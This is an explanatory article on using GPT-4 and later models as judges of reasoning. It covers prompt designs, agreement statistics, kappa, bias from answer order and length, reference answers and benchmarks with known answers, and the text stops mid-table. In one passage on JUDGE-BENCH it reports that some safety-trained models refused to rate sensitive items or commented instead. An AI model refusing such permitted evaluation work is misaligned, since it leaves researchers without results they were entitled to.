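# GPT-4 as a judge of reasoning: how reliable its scores are and what its written explanations add

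## GPT-4 as a judge, and how a judge is tested

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM) that OpenAI released in March 2023. It can grade answers as well as write them. A researcher gives it instructions, a question and an answer to grade, called the candidate solution, which may come from another model or from a student. GPT-4 returns a score, usually with a few sentences of justification, called the explanation. Researchers call a model used this way an "LLM-as-a-judge", or a judge for short.

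A judge's score and its explanation can fail separately. The judge may give the right score for a bad reason, or defend a wrong score with an explanation that most readers would accept.

### Why researchers turned to GPT-4

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, and many arithmetic problems by comparing the final number with a stored answer. Neither method works for a proof or an extended argument, because there are many good ways to write one and because a true conclusion may rest on a bad step. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, developed for translation and summarization, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. They therefore give a low score to a correct proof that takes an unusual approach, and a very high score to a copy of the reference with one "not" missing.

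People can grade such answers, but slowly and at some expense. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to math, most of which have no reference answer. It proposed GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters, partly because training on human feedback had already brought such models close to human preferences. GPT-4 matched the human choice in more than 80 percent of comparisons, about as often as two humans matched each other. The method spread quickly, and easy access to the model helped. OpenAI opened GPT-4 to all paying API customers that same year and described it as its most capable model (*GPT-4 API general availability*, 2023).

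*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted 49 healthcare studies that used language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT models were judges in 36 of them and the only judges in 27. The review objects that when one GPT model grades text from another, the two share the same gaps in knowledge, so the judge tends to overlook the other model's errors. This objection applies well beyond medicine.

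### The GPT-4 family and its successors

"GPT-4" covers the original model, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These models answer without a long separate reasoning stage, unlike reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Most of the GPT-4 family is no longer available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March 2023 version, which produced the sample judgments in the paper by Zheng and colleagues, on 26 March 2026. It scheduled the June 2023 version, GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and by November these no longer appeared on its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI still offers developers GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two later versions of GPT-4o. It plans to shut all of these down on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna in their place. GPT-5 and o3 are due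 to shut down sooner, on 11 December 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

As a result, outsiders can no longer repeat many of the early experiments on the same model, at least through the ordinary interface. A university that checked its automatic grader on GPT-4o will have to check the replacement too.

Studies from 2026 tend to use newer judges, often several from different companies. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which deals with human rights cases, used GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, each on a high reasoning setting. *ContextAdapt* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Command A. A mixed panel may reduce the problem of shared gaps, but only if the models miss different things.

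### Three prompt designs

Zheng and colleagues described three prompt designs, which have stayed in use longer than the models they were first used with. A small invented example can illustrate all three. The task is to prove that the sum of two odd integers is even.

- Solution A: "Let the numbers be 2k + 1 and 2k + 1. Their sum is 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even."
- Solution B: "Let the numbers be 2k + 1 and 2m + 1. Their sum is 2k + 2m + 2 = 2(k + m + 1), which is even."

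Solution A uses the same letter twice, so it covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5. Its algebra is correct and its conclusion is true, but it does not prove the statement. A program that checked only the last line would miss the error.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees the question and both solutions, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The prompt tells it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. A good judge might write that both solutions factor out a 2 but only B allows the two numbers to differ, then choose B. The number of judgments needed to compare every pair grows quickly, since ten solutions make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

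Single answer grading costs less to run. The judge is given one solution and rates it from 1 to 10. Given only A, it might write that the solution expresses odd numbers in the usual form, adds them correctly and factors out a 2, and then award a 9. That score would be wrong even though everything in the explanation is true. Without a second solution to compare, nothing in the prompt draws attention to the missing letter. Zheng and colleagues warn that single answer grading can miss subtle differences between answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

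Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution, which the judge is meant to treat as correct. In the example, this would be a proof that uses two letters, k and m. The judge is prompted to compare the candidate with the reference and to "identify and correct any mistakes", and a judge that does so should notice that A uses only k. A reference can accompany one candidate solution or a pair. It need not come from a human expert. Zheng and colleagues had the judge solve the problem on its own first, then pasted its answer into the grading prompt. Such a reference is no better than the judge's own mathematics. Other graders add a rubric, a set of written marking rules, which here might reserve two points for letting the integers differ.

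In all of these prompts, the judge first writes its comparison or comments and then gives its verdict as a letter or number in a fixed format that a program can extract. This order is meant to let the explanation influence the score, because a language model produces text piece by piece and each piece depends only on what precedes it. But the model may still lean toward a verdict from the start and write a comparison to suit it.

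Zheng and colleagues named scalability and explainability as the two key benefits of the method. They wrote that "LLM judges provide not only scores but also explanations, making their outputs interpretable", and supported this with a sample judgment whose reasons are easy to follow. In another sample from the same paper, however, GPT-4 judged solutions to a problem in which a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. It correctly worked out the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295, the same wrong total that one of the solutions had given. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem separately, it correctly answered $280.

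That explanation is interpretable in the sense that anybody who redoes the sum will catch the mistake. Zheng and colleagues believe the judge made the mistake because the candidate solutions misled it, but the explanation contains no hint of this. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what actually determined the score.

### Reliability and validity

Nobody can observe the quality of a piece of reasoning directly, any more than they can observe intelligence or political ideology. Social scientists have methods for measuring such things, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, set out to bring these methods into computer science. The basic distinction is between reliability, whether repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity, whether the score measures what it is supposed to.

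One of their examples of poor reliability is a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching does not change that much in a year. Reliable scores can still be wrong, as when a judge gives solution A an undeserved 9 on every run. Averaging over many runs reduces random error but not consistent error.

Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, of which three matter most for judges. Face validity means that the measurements look plausible. They describe it as a "sniff test" and a precondition for the other aspects, since absurd scores discredit a measure, but plausible scores alone establish little. Content validity means that the measure captures everything it is meant to measure and nothing else. A judge of proofs has poor content validity if it rewards tidy notation or checks only the conclusion.

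Scores have convergent validity if they correlate with other, already validated measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that predict reoffending using arrests as a stand-in for crimes. The tools' results would probably agree, but this agreement would hide a shared flaw, since some crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests are mistaken. Similarly, two judges that both overlook the repeated letter in solution A will agree about it.

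Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, applied this framework to language models as judges. They point out that the early studies relied mainly on convergent validity, correlating the judge's scores with human scores. They doubt that the human scores were a sound standard. Their main example is SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at several summaries together. Later studies compared those ratings with scores from judges that used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, sometimes with a different definition of fluency and sometimes with none.

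Several studies found that judges correlate better with human raters when they write out their reasoning, and presented this as a gain in transparency. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, none of these studies tested whether the explanations were faithful. Some did not evaluate the explanations at all, and others checked only that they were coherent or consistent. Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that this work mostly establishes face validity, which language models already have plenty of, because their output tends to read well even when it is wrong.

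The argument points to missing evidence but does not show that the explanations are unfaithful. It also rests on a qualitative reading of commonly cited papers, which Chehbouni and colleagues call "not exhaustive". Consistency may be evidence of reliability more than of face validity, but either way, a judge could repeat the same coherent explanation a hundred times while something else, such as the length of the solution, determined the score. To find out, a researcher has to change the solution's length, see whether the score changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions length.

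Narrow checking is also common outside computer science. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks, from 27 articles in leading journals, in which researchers had used a language model as a measuring instrument. More than three quarters of the tasks had a test of convergent validity. Eight had no reported validation, and 28 of the other 42 had only one kind.

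### Agreement, chance and two kinds of error

Most published evidence on judges consists of agreement figures, which can mislead. In an invented example, mathematicians mark 100 solutions carefully enough for their verdicts to count as correct, and a judge then passes or fails the same solutions.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Flawed solutions | 7 | 3 | 10 |
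| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Here it is 88 + 3 out of 100, or 91 percent. The false pass rate, the share of flawed solutions that the judge accepts, is 7 out of 10, or 70 percent. The false fail rate, the share of sound solutions that the judge rejects, is 2 out of 90, or about 2 percent. The judge misses most flawed solutions, and its agreement is high only because such solutions are rare. A judge that passed every solution would reach 90 percent agreement.

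Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The mathematicians pass 90 percent of the solutions and the judge passes 95 percent. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of the solutions and both would fail 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent, so p_e is 0.86. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, which is exactly what the judge that passes everything gets, means agreement no better than chance.

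Researchers disagree about whether kappa solves the problem. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a paper on errors in descriptions of satellite and aerial images, prefers kappa to raw accuracy when one class is rare, because kappa penalizes a rater who always gives the same answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects that kappa can fall close to zero when one class is rare, even for a rater who handles that class well, and that it measures consistency between two raters when the aim is to measure accuracy.

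Kappa and percent agreement both depend on the mix of sound and flawed solutions. In a batch of 99 sound solutions and one flawed one, a judge that catches the flawed one but rejects four sound ones has a false pass rate of zero but a kappa of only 0.32, lower than that of the judge in the table. If the judge in the table kept its error rates but faced 50 sound and 50 flawed solutions, its agreement would drop from 91 to about 64 percent. The false pass and false fail rates do not depend on the mix in this way, although the false pass rate here is a rough estimate because it rests on ten flawed solutions.

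For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It doesn't show whether the judge is more lenient than the experts. If experts give three solutions 3, 5 and 7 points and the judge gives them 5, 7 and 9, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 6 the judge passes two solutions and the experts pass one. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that even judges with "almost perfect" agreement could produce many false findings of a difference between systems.

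Judges from 2026 show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *ContextAdapt*, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict on 90.8 percent of the items in the main dataset, with a kappa of 0.453. On a second dataset, their agreement was lower, at 83.7 percent, but kappa was higher, at 0.491. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all of them. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The gap was smaller in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which compared Claude Opus 4.6 with six human annotators on a yes-or-no question and reported 86.7 percent agreement with a kappa of 0.71, close to the 0.76 among the annotators themselves.

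## Agreement between GPT-4 and human raters

The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other comes mainly from a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1 and three smaller open models, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The researchers paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. Each rater read a question with two anonymous answers, voted for one or declared a tie, and did the same for the follow-up question. The raters cast about 3,000 votes in total.

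GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the answers in opposite orders. The researchers counted a win for an answer only if GPT-4 chose it both times, and they recorded a tie if the verdict changed.

They also compared GPT-4's judgments with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The votes came from 2,114 IP addresses.

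### How ties change the result

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a random question. They calculated it once with all verdicts and once with only the comparisons where both raters made a clear choice.

| | All verdicts | Clear choices only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans, first question | 63% | 81% |
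| GPT-4 and a human, follow-up question | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans, follow-up question | 67% | 82% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The widely quoted figures are 85 percent agreement between GPT-4 and humans and 81 percent between humans, but they count only clear choices. On the first question, this restriction removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and humans, or 36 percent. It also raised the agreement expected from random guessing from a third to a half. Many of the removed comparisons were presumably difficult ones, where people saw no difference or GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers. With all verdicts included, GPT-4's agreement with humans was slightly higher than agreement between humans on the first question and slightly lower on the follow-up.

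In the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4's lead over the other judges depends on which verdicts are counted. On clear choices alone, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87 percent of the time, Claude-v1 84 percent and GPT-3.5 83 percent. With all verdicts included, GPT-4 agreed 64 percent of the time and the other two 53 and 54 percent. The weaker judges made fewer clear choices, so leaving out the rest raised their figures more.

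Agreement also depends on how evenly matched the compared models are. On clear choices, it ranged from 70 percent for closely matched models to nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones. The 2023 experiment included some easy comparisons, since LLaMA-13B had no training as a chat assistant and GPT-4 was the best model at the time. A developer checking whether a new version of a model is slightly better than the last can expect agreement closer to 70 percent.

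Newer judges have barely improved on the 2023 result. In *Reliability without Validity*, all 21 judges agreed with humans on between 79 and 85 percent of the MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties declared by the humans. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 83.2 percent, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 83.6. The same judges differ far more on tests with known answers, so MT-Bench votes are little help in telling which of two strong judges is better.

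### The effect of order and length

To measure the effect of answer order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, which produced pairs of answers similar in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65 percent of the pairs. It chose whichever answer came first for 30 percent and whichever came second for 5 percent. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46 percent of the pairs and Claude-v1 on 24 percent.

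This test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8 percent of its verdicts stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped. Its consistency also varied by subject, from 86 percent on math and coding questions to 42 percent on writing and 36 percent on humanities. However, Zheng and colleagues note that judges' confident verdicts on math are often wrong. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's overall consistency to 77.5 percent, but its agreement with humans stayed about the same.

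One example concerns business etiquette in Japan. When answer A was shown first, GPT-4 wrote that A was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. When B was shown first, it wrote the same about B. Either explanation would satisfy a reader who saw only one of them.

The order in which two texts are presented still affects recent judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each and did not allow ties. Swapping the order reversed 24 percent of the verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b and 53 percent of those from DeepSeek-V3.1. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compare texts that people had already rated. As in 2023, order mattered mostly in close contests, where the human ratings were similar.

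Some judges now favor the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall preference for either position. Yet *Reliability without Validity* reports that on MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 percentage points from an even split between the two positions, about the same as GPT-4o. A result from one task evidently doesn't carry over to another. An even split can also be misleading, because a judge that wrongly favors the first answer half the time and the second answer the other half will appear to have no bias.

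To test whether judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. GPT-4 failed on two of the 23 answers (8.7 percent), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21. One padded answer on molecular biology described the same two processes twice. GPT-3.5 credited it with more detail, whereas GPT-4 pointed out the repetition.

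*Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). It looked at ordinary differences in length and did not repeat the padding test. Both results are reassuring about chat answers, but neither involves a long argument with a hidden mistake.

### Agreement on other tasks

MT-Bench measures which of two chat answers people prefer. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested judges on a much wider range of tasks. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 existing datasets containing more than 70,000 human-rated items, from translations to medical advice. They gave 11 models the human raters' instructions, where available, and told the models to answer without an explanation.

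GPT-4o matched or beat the other models on average, but its average agreement with human raters was modest. Its kappa was 0.28 on tasks with fixed categories. On graded scales, its rank correlation with human scores, which compares only the order of the items, was 0.50. Kappa varied widely between tasks, from 0.84 on one test of instruction following to 0.01 on medical safety and below zero on the toxicity of conversations. Safety training explains part of the failure on sensitive topics, since some models refused to give a rating or offered comments instead, and the researchers replaced invalid responses with random ones.

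Four of the datasets contain step-by-step reasoning that people had rated. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.82 for grade-school math problems, 0.57 for two reading comprehension datasets, and 0.49 for a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Good agreement on simple math therefore doesn't establish good agreement on reasoning in general. Bavaresco and colleagues also asked the judges to reason in writing before answering, but this did not reliably improve agreement on JUDGE-BENCH.

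Low agreement between a model and human raters may only mean that people disagree with each other about the task. To rule this out, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, chose a task on which people rarely disagree, marking answers to trivia questions right or wrong. Human markers agreed with the human majority 98.5 percent of the time. Nine models answered 400 questions, and thirteen judges, including GPT-4 Turbo and two simple text-matching programs, marked the answers using reference answers.

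Even here, the best judges gave some models scores up to 5 points out of 100 away from the human score, and judges with more than 90 percent agreement could be more than 10 points off. The size of the gap depends on the direction of the errors as well as their number. If a judge wrongly passes five answers in a hundred and wrongly fails another five, the total is still correct, but if it wrongly passes ten, the total is 10 points too high. A gap of more than 10 points requires more than 10 percent disagreement, so the largest gaps presumably come from models on which the judge agreed with humans less often than it did on average.

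One of the text-matching programs checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response. It agreed with humans much less than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it ranked the nine models about as well, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Its errors were similar from model to model, so they had little effect on the ranking.

### Judging legal reasoning

Law is a useful test of reasoning outside mathematics because a legal answer has to apply rules to facts, and experts can disagree about how well it does. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, GPT-5.4 analyzed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges compared its analysis with the court's, scoring each of four steps, such as whether the restriction was lawful, from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness.

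The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle several raters and graded scores. Alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. But the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average student score (0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5). The paper concludes that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people, since they seem to share a scoring pattern of their own.

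The students' low alpha overstates their disagreement. Their scores were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, but nearly all the scores were high, so chance would produce much of that agreement. The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts used for GPT-5.4 in the same order of quality.

Noise in the human scores also limits the correlations. If individual raters correlate with each other at r, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average of three raters at 3r / (1 + 2r). Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average is at most the square root of its reliability. With r at 0.09, the reliability is about 0.23 and the limit about 0.48. This limit is rough because alpha is not quite the same as a correlation, but GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks much better against 0.48 than against 1. The evidence for a shared pattern is also mixed. When the raters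 scored how concise the analysis was, the judges' alpha was only 0.08, slightly lower than the students' 0.11.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what people and models disagree about. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam, all using the same question, official grading rules and model answer.

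In one essay, the candidate reached the right conclusions about a company's liability but did not cite the section of the law that was decisive in the model answer. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1 point out of 10. The other two thought the candidate had covered the substance of the section without naming it, and gave 7 and 8. The grading rules do not settle this disagreement. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 6, and all three AI models' explanations mentioned the missing section.

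The examiners' average score is 5.3, so the models came close to a score that no examiner thought the essay deserved. A researcher who compared the models only with that average would count this as a success. On the three essays with this problem, 22 of the 26 models scored close to the more generous examiners, and none consistently followed the strict one. On the other 12 essays, agreement was high among both the examiners (alpha of 0.73) and the three main models (0.79). The sample is only 15 answers from one area of law, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, the models' close agreement on the disputed essays did not reveal that trained examiners read the rules in two different ways.

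### From agreement to good judgment

People often defend model judges by arguing that they can't be expected to agree with humans more than humans agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's 85 percent agreement with humans to the 81 percent agreement between humans.

Taken literally, the defense is wrong, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, or 33 percent, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67 percent. Any judge that tends to side with the majority can therefore beat the human figure. The real upper limit is how often the majority verdict matches an individual vote. On the first question, this was 81 percent for all verdicts and 90 percent for clear choices. GPT-4 reached 66 and 85 percent, so it was well short of the limit when ties counted and fairly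 close when they did not. The limit is slightly too high, because each vote helps form the majority it is compared with.

A judge can agree with humans about as well as they agree with each other and still make different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied what chatbots do when users disagree with them. Its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned one of four labels to what happened to the chatbot's original claim. The judge had a kappa of 0.52 with a human annotator, close to the 0.54 between two annotators. But on the items where both annotators chose the same label, the judge chose it only 44.9 percent of the time, which suggests that the difficulty of the labels does not fully explain its mistakes. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, for whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, this rose to 85.2 percent. The similar kappas did not show that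 the judge could make this basic distinction but not the finer ones.

A judge's agreement with human raters is more convincing when the raters agree closely with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked the scores that judges, including GPT-5.4 mini, gave to models' attempts at discovering scientific laws. The judges' kappas with the combined expert labels ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, and each was within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. This is good evidence that these judges can stand in for these experts on these criteria.

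A model judge's agreement with human raters depends heavily on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the SummEval news summaries, which both experts and paid online workers had rated. Scores from one open model, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the online workers' ratings. The workers were not rating at random, since one worker's scores correlated at about 0.6 with the average of the others. The experts' scores predicted the workers' ratings no better than the model's did.

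Bavaresco and colleagues found the reverse, with every model closer to non-experts than to experts. However, their experts and non-experts rated different datasets. Narayanan's comparison is fairer because both groups rated the same summaries, but it is imperfect because the experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating. On MT-Bench, the human standard was not entirely fixed, since some raters were willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's explanation.

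A judge's rate of agreement with people can reveal little about its accuracy. Suppose that one of two answers is better and that people identify it 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, two people will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time, close to the human agreement rate on MT-Bench. A judge that agrees with these people 85 percent of the time has an accuracy of about 94 percent if its errors are independent of theirs, but only 75 percent if it makes all their mistakes and some of its own.

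GPT-4 and human raters may make the same mistakes, since a hurried reader and a language model may both rate a fluent but wrong argument highly. Votes alone cannot show how often this happens, so researchers need questions with known answers. In the 2023 paper's small test of ten math questions, GPT-4 often marked wrong answers as correct.

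## Tests in which the correct answer is known

When the correct answers are known, researchers can check a judge's verdicts against them instead of against people's opinions, so a verdict that repeats a human mistake counts as wrong.

Tests with known answers also reveal differences between judges that tests based on human votes miss. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) ran several judges on MT-Bench, which uses human votes, and on a new set of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were practically tied, at 79.0, 79.5 and 79.5 percent. On the new pairs, they scored 52.3, 56.6 and 64.3 percent.

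### The ten-question math test

The 2023 paper that made the case for GPT-4 as a judge also gave early evidence that it can accept wrong answers to math questions. Zheng and colleagues took ten math questions, each with answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. They showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments, and counted a failure whenever it called a wrong answer correct.

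| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|
| Compare the two answers (default prompt) | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem, then grade | 6 of 20 |
| Grade with its own answer, written separately, as the reference | 3 of 20 |

Under the default prompt, GPT-4 reads the question and both answers and starts comparing them without being required to solve the problem first. Lack of mathematical ability can't explain some of its errors, because they came on elementary problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, such as the book purchase in which it copied a candidate's total of $295.

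The second prompt has GPT-4 solve the problem before grading, but the prompt also contains the candidate answers. Zheng and colleagues found that in many cases GPT-4's solution contained exactly the same mistake as those answers.

The third method, reference-guided grading, keeps the candidates out of sight until GPT-4 has solved the problem, so their mistakes cannot affect its solution.

The test has only 20 judgments, and they are not independent because they come from ten questions. The drop from 14 failures to 3 is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

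### When the judge cannot answer the question

A judge's own answer is a useful reference only if it is right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's 40 math and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). In its reference answer, GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a judge that used this reference would reject every correct answer.

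Krumdick and colleagues corrected the 15 references by hand. They also worked with business and finance experts to write 160 new questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Many involve calculation, such as working out how a lease on telephones affects a company's accounts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, which left 1,036. They also used these to build 604 pairs of one right and one wrong response.

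Five of the models then acted as judges under three conditions: with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts (kappa), split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly itself, which it did about 70 percent of the time.

| | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
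| Pairs, GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Pairs, GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Single responses, GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single responses, GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its own answer did not help it judge (the fall from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error), but the human reference helped a lot. Across all pairs, GPT-4o's own answers raised its kappa from 0.47 to 0.64, but the gain came from the questions it could already answer.

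The human references seem to have helped mainly because they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o got right, Krumdick and colleagues found a kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had checked them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately altered to be wrong. Judges given a wrong reference rejected many correct responses, although they occasionally detected the error and disregarded the reference. A reference taken from an unrelated question did much less harm.

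The paper also reports that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge that relies on its own answers. This held for single responses, where the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own answers. For pairs, GPT-4o was still ahead, 0.64 to 0.56. The analysts had the same human references when they marked the responses, which may have slightly raised their agreement with the judges.

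### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

JudgeBench is a harder test, with 350 pairs of answers to college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, and problems from math and programming competitions. GPT-4o answered each question several times. Tan and colleagues kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer to each with a wrong one. Because both answers come from the same model, their style is little help in telling which is right.

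Each judge sees every pair of answers in both orders. It scores a point if it picks the right answer at least once and never picks the wrong one. GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent with a prompt that asked only for a preference, and 56.6 percent when instructed to write its own answer before comparing the pair.

In the first result, GPT-4o failed on about half the pairs, but it did better than random guessing. A judge that guessed at random each time it saw a pair would pick the right answer in both orders only 25 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues put chance at 50 percent and describe the result as no better than guessing, but that figure applies to a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer when the order is switched.

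Reasoning models did much better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1 percent and OpenAI's o1-preview 75.4 percent with the prompt that asks for an answer first. o3-mini's score rose from 70.6 to 80.9 percent, the highest in the paper, as the researchers increased its reasoning effort. At the highest setting it judged all 42 coding pairs correctly but only 67.5 percent of the knowledge pairs, presumably because a model can't make up for a missing fact by thinking longer. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and today's models would probably score higher.

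Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions directly. Overall, a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy as a solver. GPT-4o scored 56.6 percent as a judge and 54.6 percent as a solver, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 and 64.6 percent. GPT-4o's two scores were further apart in math and coding. It judged 75 percent of the math pairs correctly but solved only 59 percent of the problems, while in coding it solved 74 percent and judged only 60 percent correctly.

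The scores also depend on which model wrote the answers. When the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead of GPT-4o's, Claude's score fell from 64.3 to 44.8 percent, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6 to 53.9. A model seems to have particular trouble with its own mistakes, which is a problem for developers who use one model both to write answers and to grade them.

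### Finding the wrong step

A judge can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. To detect this, several benchmarks require the judge to identify the first error in the solution's reasoning.

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected about 3,000 solutions to grade-school math problems, roughly half of them wrong. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 91.8 percent of the wrong solutions, but it identified the first wrong step in only 48.8 percent of all the wrong solutions and also gave the right reason in 46.3 percent. For 43 percent of the wrong solutions, its verdict was correct but it pointed to the wrong step.

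*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested only whether judges could tell if a response contained an error, but its benchmark, ReaLMistake, includes errors made by GPT-4. The responses came from three tasks: writing a math problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question has an answer. The table shows the share of GPT-4's errors that each judge caught.

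| | Math problems | Claims | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
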